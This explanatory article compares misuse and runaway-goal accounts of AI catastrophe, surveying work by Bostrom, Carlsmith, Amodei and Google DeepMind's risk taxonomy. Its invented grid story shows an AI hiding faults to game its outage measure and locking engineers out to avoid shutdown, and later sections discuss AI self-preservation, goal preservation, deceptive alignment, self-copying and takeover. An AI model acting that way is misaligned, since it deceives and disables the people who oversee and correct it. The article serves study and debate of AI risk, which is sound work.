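# Deliberate misuse or a runaway goal: two accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe

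## Two accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe

Many researchers and governments take seriously the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning very large-scale harm, such as mass death. Arguments for that possibility take two main forms. In the misuse framing, the main route to catastrophe is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, above all with biological or chemical weapons or with attacks on computer systems and infrastructure. In the runaway-goal framing, the main route is a capable AI system pursuing a goal nobody meant it to have. Two invented stories illustrate the difference.

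In the misuse account, a man with no training in biology wants to kill as many people as he can. He would fail alone, but he has an AI system that answers questions the way a patient expert would. When he describes his plan to spread a disease, the system corrects his mistakes and tells him what to try next. Two million people die, and the system has done nothing that he did not ask for.

In the other story, the company that runs a large electricity grid hands its daily operation to an AI system it has trained to keep the number of reported outages low. Everyone involved wants a reliable grid, but the system has learned from its training that unreported faults don't count. For two years it hides small faults, and the figures look excellent. When engineers notice and try to switch it off, it locks them out, because a shutdown would appear in the figures as an outage. In January the grid fails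 and stays down for weeks. Two million people die, many of them from cold.

In the disease story, the user has a bad aim and the AI does what the user asks, and does it well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says that in misuse generally, the system may work exactly as its designers planned, and the danger comes from human intent. In the grid story, nobody has a bad aim. The AI does what its training happened to reward, which is not what anyone wanted.

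The remedies differ just as much. In the disease story, the system did harm by doing what its user wanted. The missing safeguard could have been a refusal, a check on who was using the system, or a barrier unrelated to AI, such as a supplier that screens orders for synthetic DNA. None of these would have helped in the grid story, because the operator was a respectable company with a respectable purpose and would have passed any vetting. A system that followed the operator's wishes more faithfully would have saved everyone. To prevent the disaster, the operator needed a better measure of success than reported outages, tests that could expose the hidden faults, and an off switch out of the system's reach.

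People like the man in the disease story do exist. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) begins its chapter on malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with poison in March 1995. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. According to the paper, the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, which was far beyond its means. The basic worry in the misuse account is that AI will bring the next such group closer to achieving its aim.

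Some large harms fit neither account. For example, competition among many companies or states could cause great harm even if nobody deliberately misuses AI and no AI system pursues a runaway goal.

### Models, agents and open weights

Both accounts are mostly about general-purpose AI systems, which can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and do much else, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. The core of a general-purpose system is a model, a program that developers train on enormous amounts of data instead of writing out rules for it to follow. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

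A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change quickly. Few organisations can afford to build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than thirty countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Frontier models matter to both accounts because new capabilities, including dangerous ones, tend to appear in them first.

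A chatbot gives its user text, and the user decides what to do with it. An AI agent carries out a task itself, over many steps and with little or no supervision. Its developers connect a model to tools such as a browser, a command line or a memory, and someone gives it a goal in ordinary language. Because people have fewer chances to step in before a mistake does damage, Bengio and colleagues treat the failures of agents as potentially more harmful than those of systems that only produce text. The grid story could only happen with an agent, whereas the man in the disease story needed no more than a chatbot.

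Who holds the weights also matters. A developer that keeps them on its own servers and lets customers send in requests can refuse some requests, watch for suspicious patterns and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Alternatively, it can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Researchers and firms with little money can then study and adapt the model, and a hospital, for example, can run it without sending patient records to another company. But the developer cannot take the weights back, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests and run it where nobody is watching.

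Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. If the same lag holds for dangerous capabilities, which the tests do not directly show, a company that carefully guards such a capability protects the rest of the world for only months, perhaps a year. Theft would shorten that time, since stolen weights are about as dangerous as published ones.

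Whether the model ran on a company's servers or had been downloaded matters a great deal in the disease story but hardly at all in the grid story. If the man used a model on a company's servers, the company had a chance to stop him. If he had downloaded it, only the DNA supplier, the police and the public health service still had a chance to prevent a catastrophe.

### What a system can do and what it pursues

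A system's capabilities are what it can do and how well. Its goal here means the outcome its behaviour tends towards. A system can be capable and still pursue a goal its developers did not intend, as researchers have shown on a small scale. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still find its way around as well as before. The researchers had meant it to get the coin, but going to that spot had worked equally well in training, and the agent had learned to do that instead.

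Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developer intended. The term applies whether or not the system has an inner life. Bengio and colleagues define even a loaded term like deception only by a system's outputs and their effects, and they leave open whether any AI system is conscious. Observers infer a goal in this sense from the system's behaviour, and they can be wrong, particularly when the system has only run in conditions where the intended and unintended goals lead to the same actions.

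In the misuse framing, a person supplies the goal and the machine supplies the capability. The runaway-goal framing requires more of the machine. In a severe loss of control, AI systems act outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, Bengio and colleagues look for a combination of three factors: capabilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. The grid story has all three, since the system could hide faults and lock out engineers, tended to do so, and was running a grid.

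Some AI capabilities would be useful in either case. Skill at breaking into computers helps criminals, and it would also help an AI system copy itself to machines where its developer could not reach it. The two accounts would overlap if a person instructed an AI system to escape human oversight, because the loss of control would then begin with deliberate misuse.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

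Comparisons of the two accounts often go wrong because one side has a terrible disaster in mind and the other has the end of humanity. Catastrophic risk is the wider category and covers any chance of harm on a very large scale. Writers set the threshold differently. Grey and Segerie set it at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, with eventual recovery still possible. Their examples are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Because they count people affected rather than people killed, a disaster with two million deaths might or might not qualify.

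Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a loss from which humanity could never recover. Hendrycks and colleagues give a permanent dystopia as an example of such a loss. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) distinguish existential disasters from others by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential disaster is extreme on both measures and affects all or nearly all future generations.

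In Vold and Harris's discussion of nuclear war, the world's arsenal plainly poses a catastrophic risk, but experts consider human extinction fairly unlikely. The explosions would not reach everyone, so extinction, if it happened, would more likely follow over years as land became uninhabitable and essential resources ran short. Vold and Harris think that AI, too, is more likely to threaten extinction indirectly than directly.

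Misuse and runaway goals could each lead to extinction or to a catastrophe that most people survive, though much of the debate links misuse with catastrophe and runaway goals with extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a pandemic engineered with the help of AI could threaten humanity's existence, while the runaway goal in the grid story leaves nearly everyone alive. Someone who thinks misuse is the likelier source of a catastrophe may agree entirely with someone who thinks a runaway goal is the likelier source of extinction.

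### From paperclips to the 2026 safety report

The best-known illustration of a runaway goal is the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goals. The machine bears humanity no ill will, but it resists any attempt to correct the mistake and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The collectively written entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips were chosen because hardly anyone would build a superintelligence to maximize them, and because they stir none of the feelings that curing cancer or winning wars would. Whether the example should worry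 anyone depends on premises about intelligence, goals and control that it assumes without defending.

Vold and Harris trace the fear of machines taking over to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines might come to rule the world, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to take control eventually. For decades Hollywood gave the idea more attention than universities did, but that changed in the 2000s and 2010s. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would have certain basic drives, such as a drive to improve themselves. In 2012 and 2014, Bostrom set out the general theses that most later versions of the argument rely on. The successes of deep learning, the technique behind today's models, then brought the subject a much larger audience.

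This literature did give some attention to human malice. Bostrom warned in 2003 that the makers of a superintelligence might build it to serve only a select group. He also feared that people would use advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. He thought a superintelligence could reduce that danger, and gave this as a reason for humanity to build one, with great care, as soon as possible.

The misuse framing gained its own literature fifteen years later, with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The paper reported the results of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Brundage and colleagues observed that malicious use had received less attention than other problems with AI, and they distinguished their subject from AI safety research, which then dealt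 with unintended harm. Their main argument was that many attacks need human labour and expertise, and that AI can make both cheaper, so that more people can carry out such attacks, more often and against more targets. One example was the fraudulent email written for a particular victim, which used to take a criminal some time to prepare.

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, which ruled out superintelligence. Later arguments about misuse have followed them in reasoning from present or nearly present systems. But the 2018 report focused on digital, physical and political security, and had no separate heading for biological weapons, which are now central to the argument.

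By 2026 a single official document covered both routes. In it, Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, the risk that developed from the paperclip story. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society and the economy, for instance through its effects on jobs. They add that the categories overlap and that including a risk does not mean it is likely. They found experts divided on loss of control, with some calling it implausible and others thinking it could result in human extinction. They judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but they based this on evidence from before December 2025, which is old for this field.

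Malicious use comes first in that report and in the surveys by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Grey and Segerie. Vold and Harris instead begin with the problem of controlling AI and give it the most room, because they consider it new with this technology, whereas people have turned other technologies into weapons before. The order of topics is not a ranking, but it raises the question of why misuse so often comes first and whether it should. A danger could reasonably come first because it is closer in time or better supported by evidence, but neither would make it the larger danger.

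## The argument from a runaway goal

In the grid story, a badly chosen measure of success led the system to hide faults and lock out the engineers. Defenders of the runaway-goal argument claim more generally that a capable enough system with almost any wrong goal would have reason to resist the people trying to correct it. Writers divide the argument differently, but most versions need five premises.

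1. People will build AI systems that are very capable and that plan in pursuit of goals.
2. A system's intelligence does not fix what its goals are.
3. Most goals give a system reason to gain resources and to stop people from shutting it down.
4. Training does not reliably give a system the goal its developers intended.
5. A system with an unintended goal could overpower human attempts to correct it.

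If all five hold, humanity could permanently lose power to a system that nobody meant to be hostile. Writers differ over how likely this is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others argue only that the risk is large enough to act on, and an objection that refutes the claim of near-certainty may not refute this weaker claim.

### Capable systems that plan

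In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes the systems he is concerned with by three properties and avoids the word "superintelligence". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. A chess program doesn't qualify, because although it plans, it models only the board.

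Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build such systems, because planning and understanding power would help with much of the work people want done. His main doubt is whether they are needed, since collections of narrow, specialised systems might do that work just as well. Events since 2021 have favoured systems that plan. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei reports that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells such systems. Coding doesn't require much strategic awareness, but managing a project with other people does, because a manager has to know who can block what.

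Amodei thinks AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one or two years away. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply in his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 below 10%. The argument does not depend on the date. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his horizon so that readers would expect to see his claims tested in their own lifetimes or their children's.

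### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the second premise the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which would not come to think that it ought to win if it were made more intelligent.

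The thesis implies that a machine could be clever enough to be dangerous without being wise enough to see that paperclips don't matter. Bostrom argues that this holds even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, because a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which minds are possible, and nobody will pick a mind at random. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a philosophy blog's discussion of Bostrom's book from that year, notes in a parenthesis that humans will program the machine's motivations. Carlsmith adds, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, that intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice. The thesis removes a reason for comfort, but the reason to expect a bad goal has to come from the premise about training.

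Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its defenders imagine something like a human mind, but more capable in every way, when they say that a superintelligence would escape human control, yet they mean only skill at finding means when they say that intelligence can serve any goal. A humanlike mind can reflect on its goals and revise them. A person raised to count sand could come to doubt the project, and presumably a superintelligence could too. If the system has only the narrower skill, Müller and Cannon ask how it would become a threat at all, since programs that play chess and Go far better than any human have never acted outside the game.

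Two replies partly answer the objection. First, a system reflecting on its final goal would need a standard to judge it by, and it might use that same goal and so reject any proposed change. Second, Carlsmith's version does not rely on a general notion of intelligence, because he lists the abilities that would make a system dangerous. A system that excels at research, hacking and persuasion is a threat whether or not it can doubt its aims. Müller and Cannon suspect that such abilities would require an understanding of people that includes their ethical reflection. Perhaps so, but a system could understand people's values without sharing them, as a good confidence trickster understands what his victims care about.

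### Why most goals favour power

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with a harmless goal can still cause harm. The drives he predicted include protecting itself, acquiring resources and guarding its goals against modification. He said that these drives would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which suggests that designers might be able to prevent them.

Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because these improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Survival is the clearest example. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, even if it places no value on its own existence.

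The same reasoning applies to the goal itself. If engineers replace a system's goal, the system will stop working towards the old one, so while it still has the old goal, it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom considers preserving the goal more basic than survival, because software can copy itself or move to another machine, and it matters little which copy continues as long as that copy keeps the goal. The argument therefore predicts that the system will resist correction, and its defenders doubt that developers could simply fix a mistake after noticing it.

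Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The comparison also shows how little the thesis depends on an AI having emotions.

Some goals are exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions one system that aims to use as few resources as possible and another that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. A system that will be finished with its goal in ten minutes has little reason to plan for its survival. Bostrom describes cases in which an agent would change its own goals, for instance so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. The premise therefore covers most, but not all, of the goals a system could have, whereas the danger depends on the goals that training tends to produce.

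The paperclip maximizer combines orthogonality and convergence, and is meant to show that a catastrophe could happen without malice in either the machine or its makers. It is not a forecast about paperclips, and it does not show that developers will create such a system. For Carlsmith, it is enough that harming people could be useful to the machine if they threaten its objectives or compete with it for resources. The machine need not want to use them as raw material.

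### Training and the intended goal

According to Carlsmith, developers usually search among possible systems for one that does well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding its objectives. The agent that ran to the coin's old location had done well until the researchers moved the coin.

Yudkowsky has argued that training corrects beliefs more reliably than goals. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training adjusts the belief. But if a system has the wrong goal and its behaviour still scores well, nothing in training pushes the goal towards the intended one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a further condition, that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system with that knowledge could behave well for as long as its developers were ready to change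 it.

Amodei rejects the objection, made by some people, that companies train models to do what humans ask, so a model would no more develop a dangerous impulse than a robot vacuum cleaner would. He compares training to growing something rather than building it, and he cites a range of unwanted behaviour that developers have already seen in tests.

Carlsmith has more serious doubts about the premise, though he defends the argument as a whole. A developer only needs a system that will not seek power in the situations it actually meets, even if its goals are imperfect. The developer can also limit the system's abilities and monitor its work. Training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it. Deception would defeat such training, but Carlsmith regards it as a fairly specific behaviour, because the system has to care about the longer term, stand to gain from being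 released, and escape the notice of people who are looking for deception.

However, a developer may release a system without being fooled. The system might be so profitable that managers overestimate their ability to control it, or a company might knowingly take the risk because its competitors are about to. So the premise can hold even if testing works fairly well.

### One goal or many motives

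Amodei mainly disputes the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. In the usual argument, as he describes it, developers train a model on many different tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model learns either a general tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning that leads it to seek power in almost any task, and it carries this over to the real world. Amodei thinks people have mistaken this vague conceptual argument for a proof, and that anyone who does not build AI systems every day is likely to underestimate how often such clean stories turn out wrong.

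He most criticises the hidden assumption that a model pursues one narrow, coherent goal and chooses everything else as a means to it. He reports that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much messier than this. Models first learn from an enormous body of human writing and inherit from it many human-like motives and characters, which he calls personas. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it installs a new goal. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model need not work out its methods from the goal alone.

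Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, answers that the number of goals does not affect the danger. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would behave just as one that wanted only paperclips. A single goal only makes the explanation easier, because there is one quantity to calculate instead of a hundred. Mowshowitz calls Amodei's description a strawman. He argues that power helps with any goal it does not directly contradict, and that it helps most when an agent is unsure what its ultimate goal will be. He also thinks that an agent that tried to be virtuous or followed fixed rules, rather than judging actions only by their results, could still conclude that it should become more powerful.

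These replies address only the word "single". A system that weighs a hundred goals against one another and then pursues them as far as it can is as dangerous as a system that pursues one goal that way. But Amodei also doubts that trained models pursue anything as far as they can, and the replies don't answer that doubt. A model may be able to work out that seizing a data centre would help it finish some software and still just write the software, because training has shaped how it works.

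Mowshowitz responds that he expects the psychological complexity to disappear as systems advance, because he sees it as a way of coping with limitations. He says the same thing happens to humans who become good enough at a particular skill. This is a prediction about systems that do not yet exist, and the comparison with human experts is weak support for it. Amodei is reasoning from present models to much more capable ones, which is no more reliable. They disagree about whether greater capability makes systems behave more like maximizers, and neither has the evidence to settle it.

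Amodei accepts a weaker version of the argument, which he still finds worrying. Models develop strange behaviour for many reasons. Some of that behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive, at first on a small scale. A model might absorb the plot of science-fiction stories in which machines rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves extermination for its treatment of animals. Or it might have a power-hungry personality, as some people do. His argument doesn't depend on any one of these examples being true. In his view, the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control is a recipe for existential danger, though not a guarantee of it.

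Mowshowitz finds this extremely modest and obvious. He thinks some AI systems will inevitably become misaligned in dangerous ways unless people act to prevent it. The weaker version holds even if instrumental convergence turns out to be a poor guide to trained models. But if strange behaviour can go in any direction, there is less reason to expect that nearly every badly trained system would resist correction, and more reason to hope that many failures would be obvious or harmless.

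### Overpowering human correction

If people can switch off a system with a wrong goal, they can repair it. So the argument that such a goal could cause a catastrophe depends on the system being able to stop them. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking system would be working against the people trying to contain it.

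Such a system would not need a body, because it could pay or blackmail people to act for it. Amodei notes that plenty of people already act on behalf of someone they have never met. The system could also copy itself, break into other computers or take over existing robots. Carlsmith thinks it might gain much of its power peacefully, by selling services that people want. It might also use violence, perhaps with biological weapons or armed drones.

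He does not regard success as inevitable. He expects smaller failures to come first, such as systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, and these might frighten governments into acting. Accidents did much to reduce the use of nuclear power, and countries have largely refrained from cloning humans. But capabilities might advance too fast for anyone to act on the warnings. Safer systems might also cost more or do less, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. And a misaligned system might behave well for years after its release, until resisting was worth the risk.

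Other AI systems might restrain a misaligned one, much as people and states restrain one another. Amodei doubts that this would be reliable, because developers use similar training methods and many systems may derive from the same few models. The systems meant to restrain a misaligned one could therefore fail in the same way at the same time.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith, who was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, estimated a probability for each step of the argument. He divided it into six premises, which differ a little from the five above. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. The last column shows the running product.

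| Carlsmith's premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build capable, planning, strategically aware systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
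| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the answer to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The two 40% estimates lower the total the most. Raising only these two to 80% would bring it to about 20%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The numbers are useful mainly because people who disagree about the total can see whether they disagree about the difficulty of alignment or about humanity's ability to recover.

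The method could also bias the answer. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower final probability. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He deliberately kept his figures consistent, so the match is weak evidence against bias. He also calls the 5% a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false. For example, a company might accidentally release a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy.

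*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* takes the complaint further. Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could instead ask what would have to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review likens this to Soares's concern that the risk might divide more naturally into several separate routes to disaster than into one chain of conditions. The choice can greatly affect the estimated risk. If safety required six things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the others, the chance of safety would be only 26%.

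Carlsmith has doubts in the other direction too. The whole picture seems to him like one very specific way things could go, and such visions of the future are usually wrong. Also, most of the people he discusses it with already worry about it.

### What misuse does not require

The misuse argument doesn't require a failure of alignment, which is one of the hardest parts of the runaway-goal argument. Amodei distinguishes misuse from what he calls autonomy risks by imagining a country of brilliant, entirely obedient mercenaries whom a terrorist might hire. Better obedience would make them more useful to the terrorist. Carlsmith's estimate covers only misaligned systems that seek power, so it excludes cases like this, where AI empowers the wrong people.

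Misuse also does not require a system that can resist correction. The disease story could happen even if the developer could switch the chatbot off at any moment, as long as the developer did not find out in time what the man was doing. A runaway goal ends in catastrophe only if the developer finds out and fails to stop the system, or if the system hides the problem until the developer can no longer stop it.

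## Accident and misuse: whose intention counts

The man in the disease story wanted people to die, while the company in the grid story wanted a reliable grid. Most classifications of AI risk start from this difference. Misuse risk comes from a person who intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm. Accident risk comes from an AI system behaving in ways that the people who built or ran it did not intend. But a single disaster can involve a developer, a company that runs the system and a user, who may all want different things. Writers who use these terms often mean different people's intentions, and some of the most serious cases change category, or fit neither, depending on whose intention counts.

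### Four classifications

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, defines an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended, caused by the poor design of an AI system. The definition sets no limit on the scale of the harm, so it covers both a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase and a paperclip maximizer.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse as the field's prevailing approach. They define misuse broadly, as using AI unethically, with malice as the clearest case. Their typical accident is a self-driving car crash caused by the car misinterpreting its surroundings. Both categories focus on one person who could have prevented the harm by acting differently, either a malicious user or a careless engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this left out structural risk,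 in which incentives and competition produce harm that no one person could prevent by behaving better.

Hendrycks and colleagues name four sources of catastrophic risk, each with a different kind of cause. Malicious use is intentional, races between companies or states are structural, failures within organisations are accidental, and "rogue AIs" are internal. Their examples of accidents include Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and an AI company might cause one by leaking a dangerous model. A runaway goal is an internal cause because the problem comes from the AI system itself. So a paperclip maximizer, which counts as an accident in the 2016 sense, does not count as one under their scheme.

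Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and helped to write its classification. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** a short sequence of the system's outputs causes harm that the developer did not intend, and the system did not know that it would.
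- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

The four schemes disagree about where a runaway goal belongs, and also about a developer that uses its own AI system to seize power.

| Scheme | Categories | A runaway goal | A developer's seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
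| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Accidents | Accident | Outside its subject |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accidents, structure | Accident | Misuse |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | Rogue AIs | Malicious use |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Misalignment | None of the four |

### What the AI system knows

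Shah and colleagues sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by subject, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. They do this because guarding against a hostile person differs from guarding against a hostile machine. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, while a mistake has no adversary.

Misalignment also differs from a mistake in that the system knows it is causing harm the developer does not want. In Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes an outage. The system in the grid story also caused a blackout that nobody wanted, but it had found the faults and hidden them, so this was misalignment.

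"Know" has a technical meaning here that does not require consciousness. A system knows in this sense if the reason for its harmful output is intrinsic, meaning that the reason is present in the system or its training, so the system could in principle predict it. The system need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings that the system had no information about. For example, if an AI system jokes about death and nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake.

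This is a very broad notion of knowledge. Under it, a lending system is misaligned if it has learned to reject applicants from minority groups too often, and so is an assistant that praises an argument because the user has said he likes it. Shah and colleagues imagine a stock-trading system whose training rewarded profit and punished insider trading only when someone caught it. The system might come to "honestly believe" that its illegal trades were legitimate. They still count it as misaligned, because the reasons for the fraud lie in its training.

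This definition is useful because nobody has to decide whether a machine sincerely believed what it said. But it also makes misalignment include a lot that has little to do with a runaway goal, such as the biased lending. Shah and colleagues worry most about a much narrower case they call deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal, knows that people want something else, and deliberately takes power away from them to achieve its own goal.

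The test may also be hard to apply after a real incident. Investigators can ask a human operator what he had been told and check his account against the records. With a model, they would have to work out what information its weights contained and whether that information affected the output.

Misuse and misalignment can also overlap. Suppose a chatbot recognises a request for help with a weapon and answers it, although its developer trained it to refuse. The user is misusing the chatbot, but the case also literally fits the definition of misalignment, since the chatbot knowingly helps to cause harm that its developer did not want. Shah and colleagues accept such overlaps and describe their areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Their example of a mixed case is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights.

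### Failing at the job and doing the wrong job

The older word "accident" covers both the burnt-out transmission line and the hidden faults, which have little in common. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates them by treating intent and competence as different dimensions of a risk. The agent that burnt out the line failed to run the grid properly, which is what people wanted it to do. The system that hid the faults was very good at keeping the number of reported outages low, but that wasn't what people wanted. Only this competent kind of accident can be a runaway goal.

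Progress affects the two kinds differently. A more capable agent would be more likely to notice that a line needed maintenance, but it would also be better at hiding faults from engineers. So someone can expect AI systems to make fewer blunders and still worry about a runaway goal. Foolish advice from a chatbot today is weak evidence that a future system will pursue the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They point out that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they admit that this is partly because they set a very high bar for severe harm. They make exceptions for military use, where competition might push states to rely on AI despite extreme stakes, and for scientific research, where a system might invent something terrible without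 realising it. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists have already warned of the danger, but without that warning an AI system might have developed such organisms in good faith. Ignorance could therefore cause a catastrophe without a runaway goal or a malicious user.

Catastrophic misuse usually requires a competent system. Chin classifies the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as both intentional and competent. If a chatbot keeps getting the chemistry wrong, someone using it to make a poison may fail to harm anyone else.

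Even for the competent kind, people disagree about whether "accident" is a good word. *Proposal*, a post on an online forum, recommends it because newcomers who hear about AI risk tend to think of misuse. If they think of an industrial accident instead, they will understand at once that nobody intended the harm. They may also see why a developer's good intentions are not enough, since nobody accepts good intentions as a safety plan for heavy machinery. One reader replied that a powerful system with its own aims would be more like an enemy in a war. Another thought "accident" was the best word for reaching the general public, but could see why some people in AI safety might object. The word suggests that something normally safe has gone wrong, whereas this reader thinks AI goes wrong by default.

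A badly trained system gets its goal by accident. If it then resists correction, the engineers are also dealing with an opponent, so the same event includes both an accident and a conflict.

### Reckless users and disobedient weapons

Suppose an investor tells an AI agent to make as much money as it can and ignores several warnings about what it is doing. The agent brings down a country's payment system. The investor did not want this but could have foreseen it. Shah and colleagues do not count this as misuse, because the investor neither asked for the harm nor intended it. They classify it as a mistake or misalignment, depending on what the agent knew. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could call it misuse, since ignoring the warnings was unethical.

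Recklessness is hard to classify by intention alone. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it under malicious use and say it can be just as dangerous. They imagine a research team that publishes a model with biological skills in the hope of saving lives, which also makes the model available to anyone who wants a weapon. If many teams could publish such a model, the least cautious one determines whether it is released. One of the schemes Chin surveys has a separate type for wilful indifference. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, rejects the two-way division altogether because he expects irresponsible and negligent deployment to matter so much.

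Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, distinguishes misuse, misalignment and accident by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse the people involved wanted it, in misalignment the AI wanted it, and in an accident those in power did not want it but an error brought it about. She then imagines AI that gives a group of people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources that they do not care about. None of the three definitions quite fits this case, because the system obeys the group without error, nobody need be careless, and the group neither wants the damage for its own sake nor regrets it.

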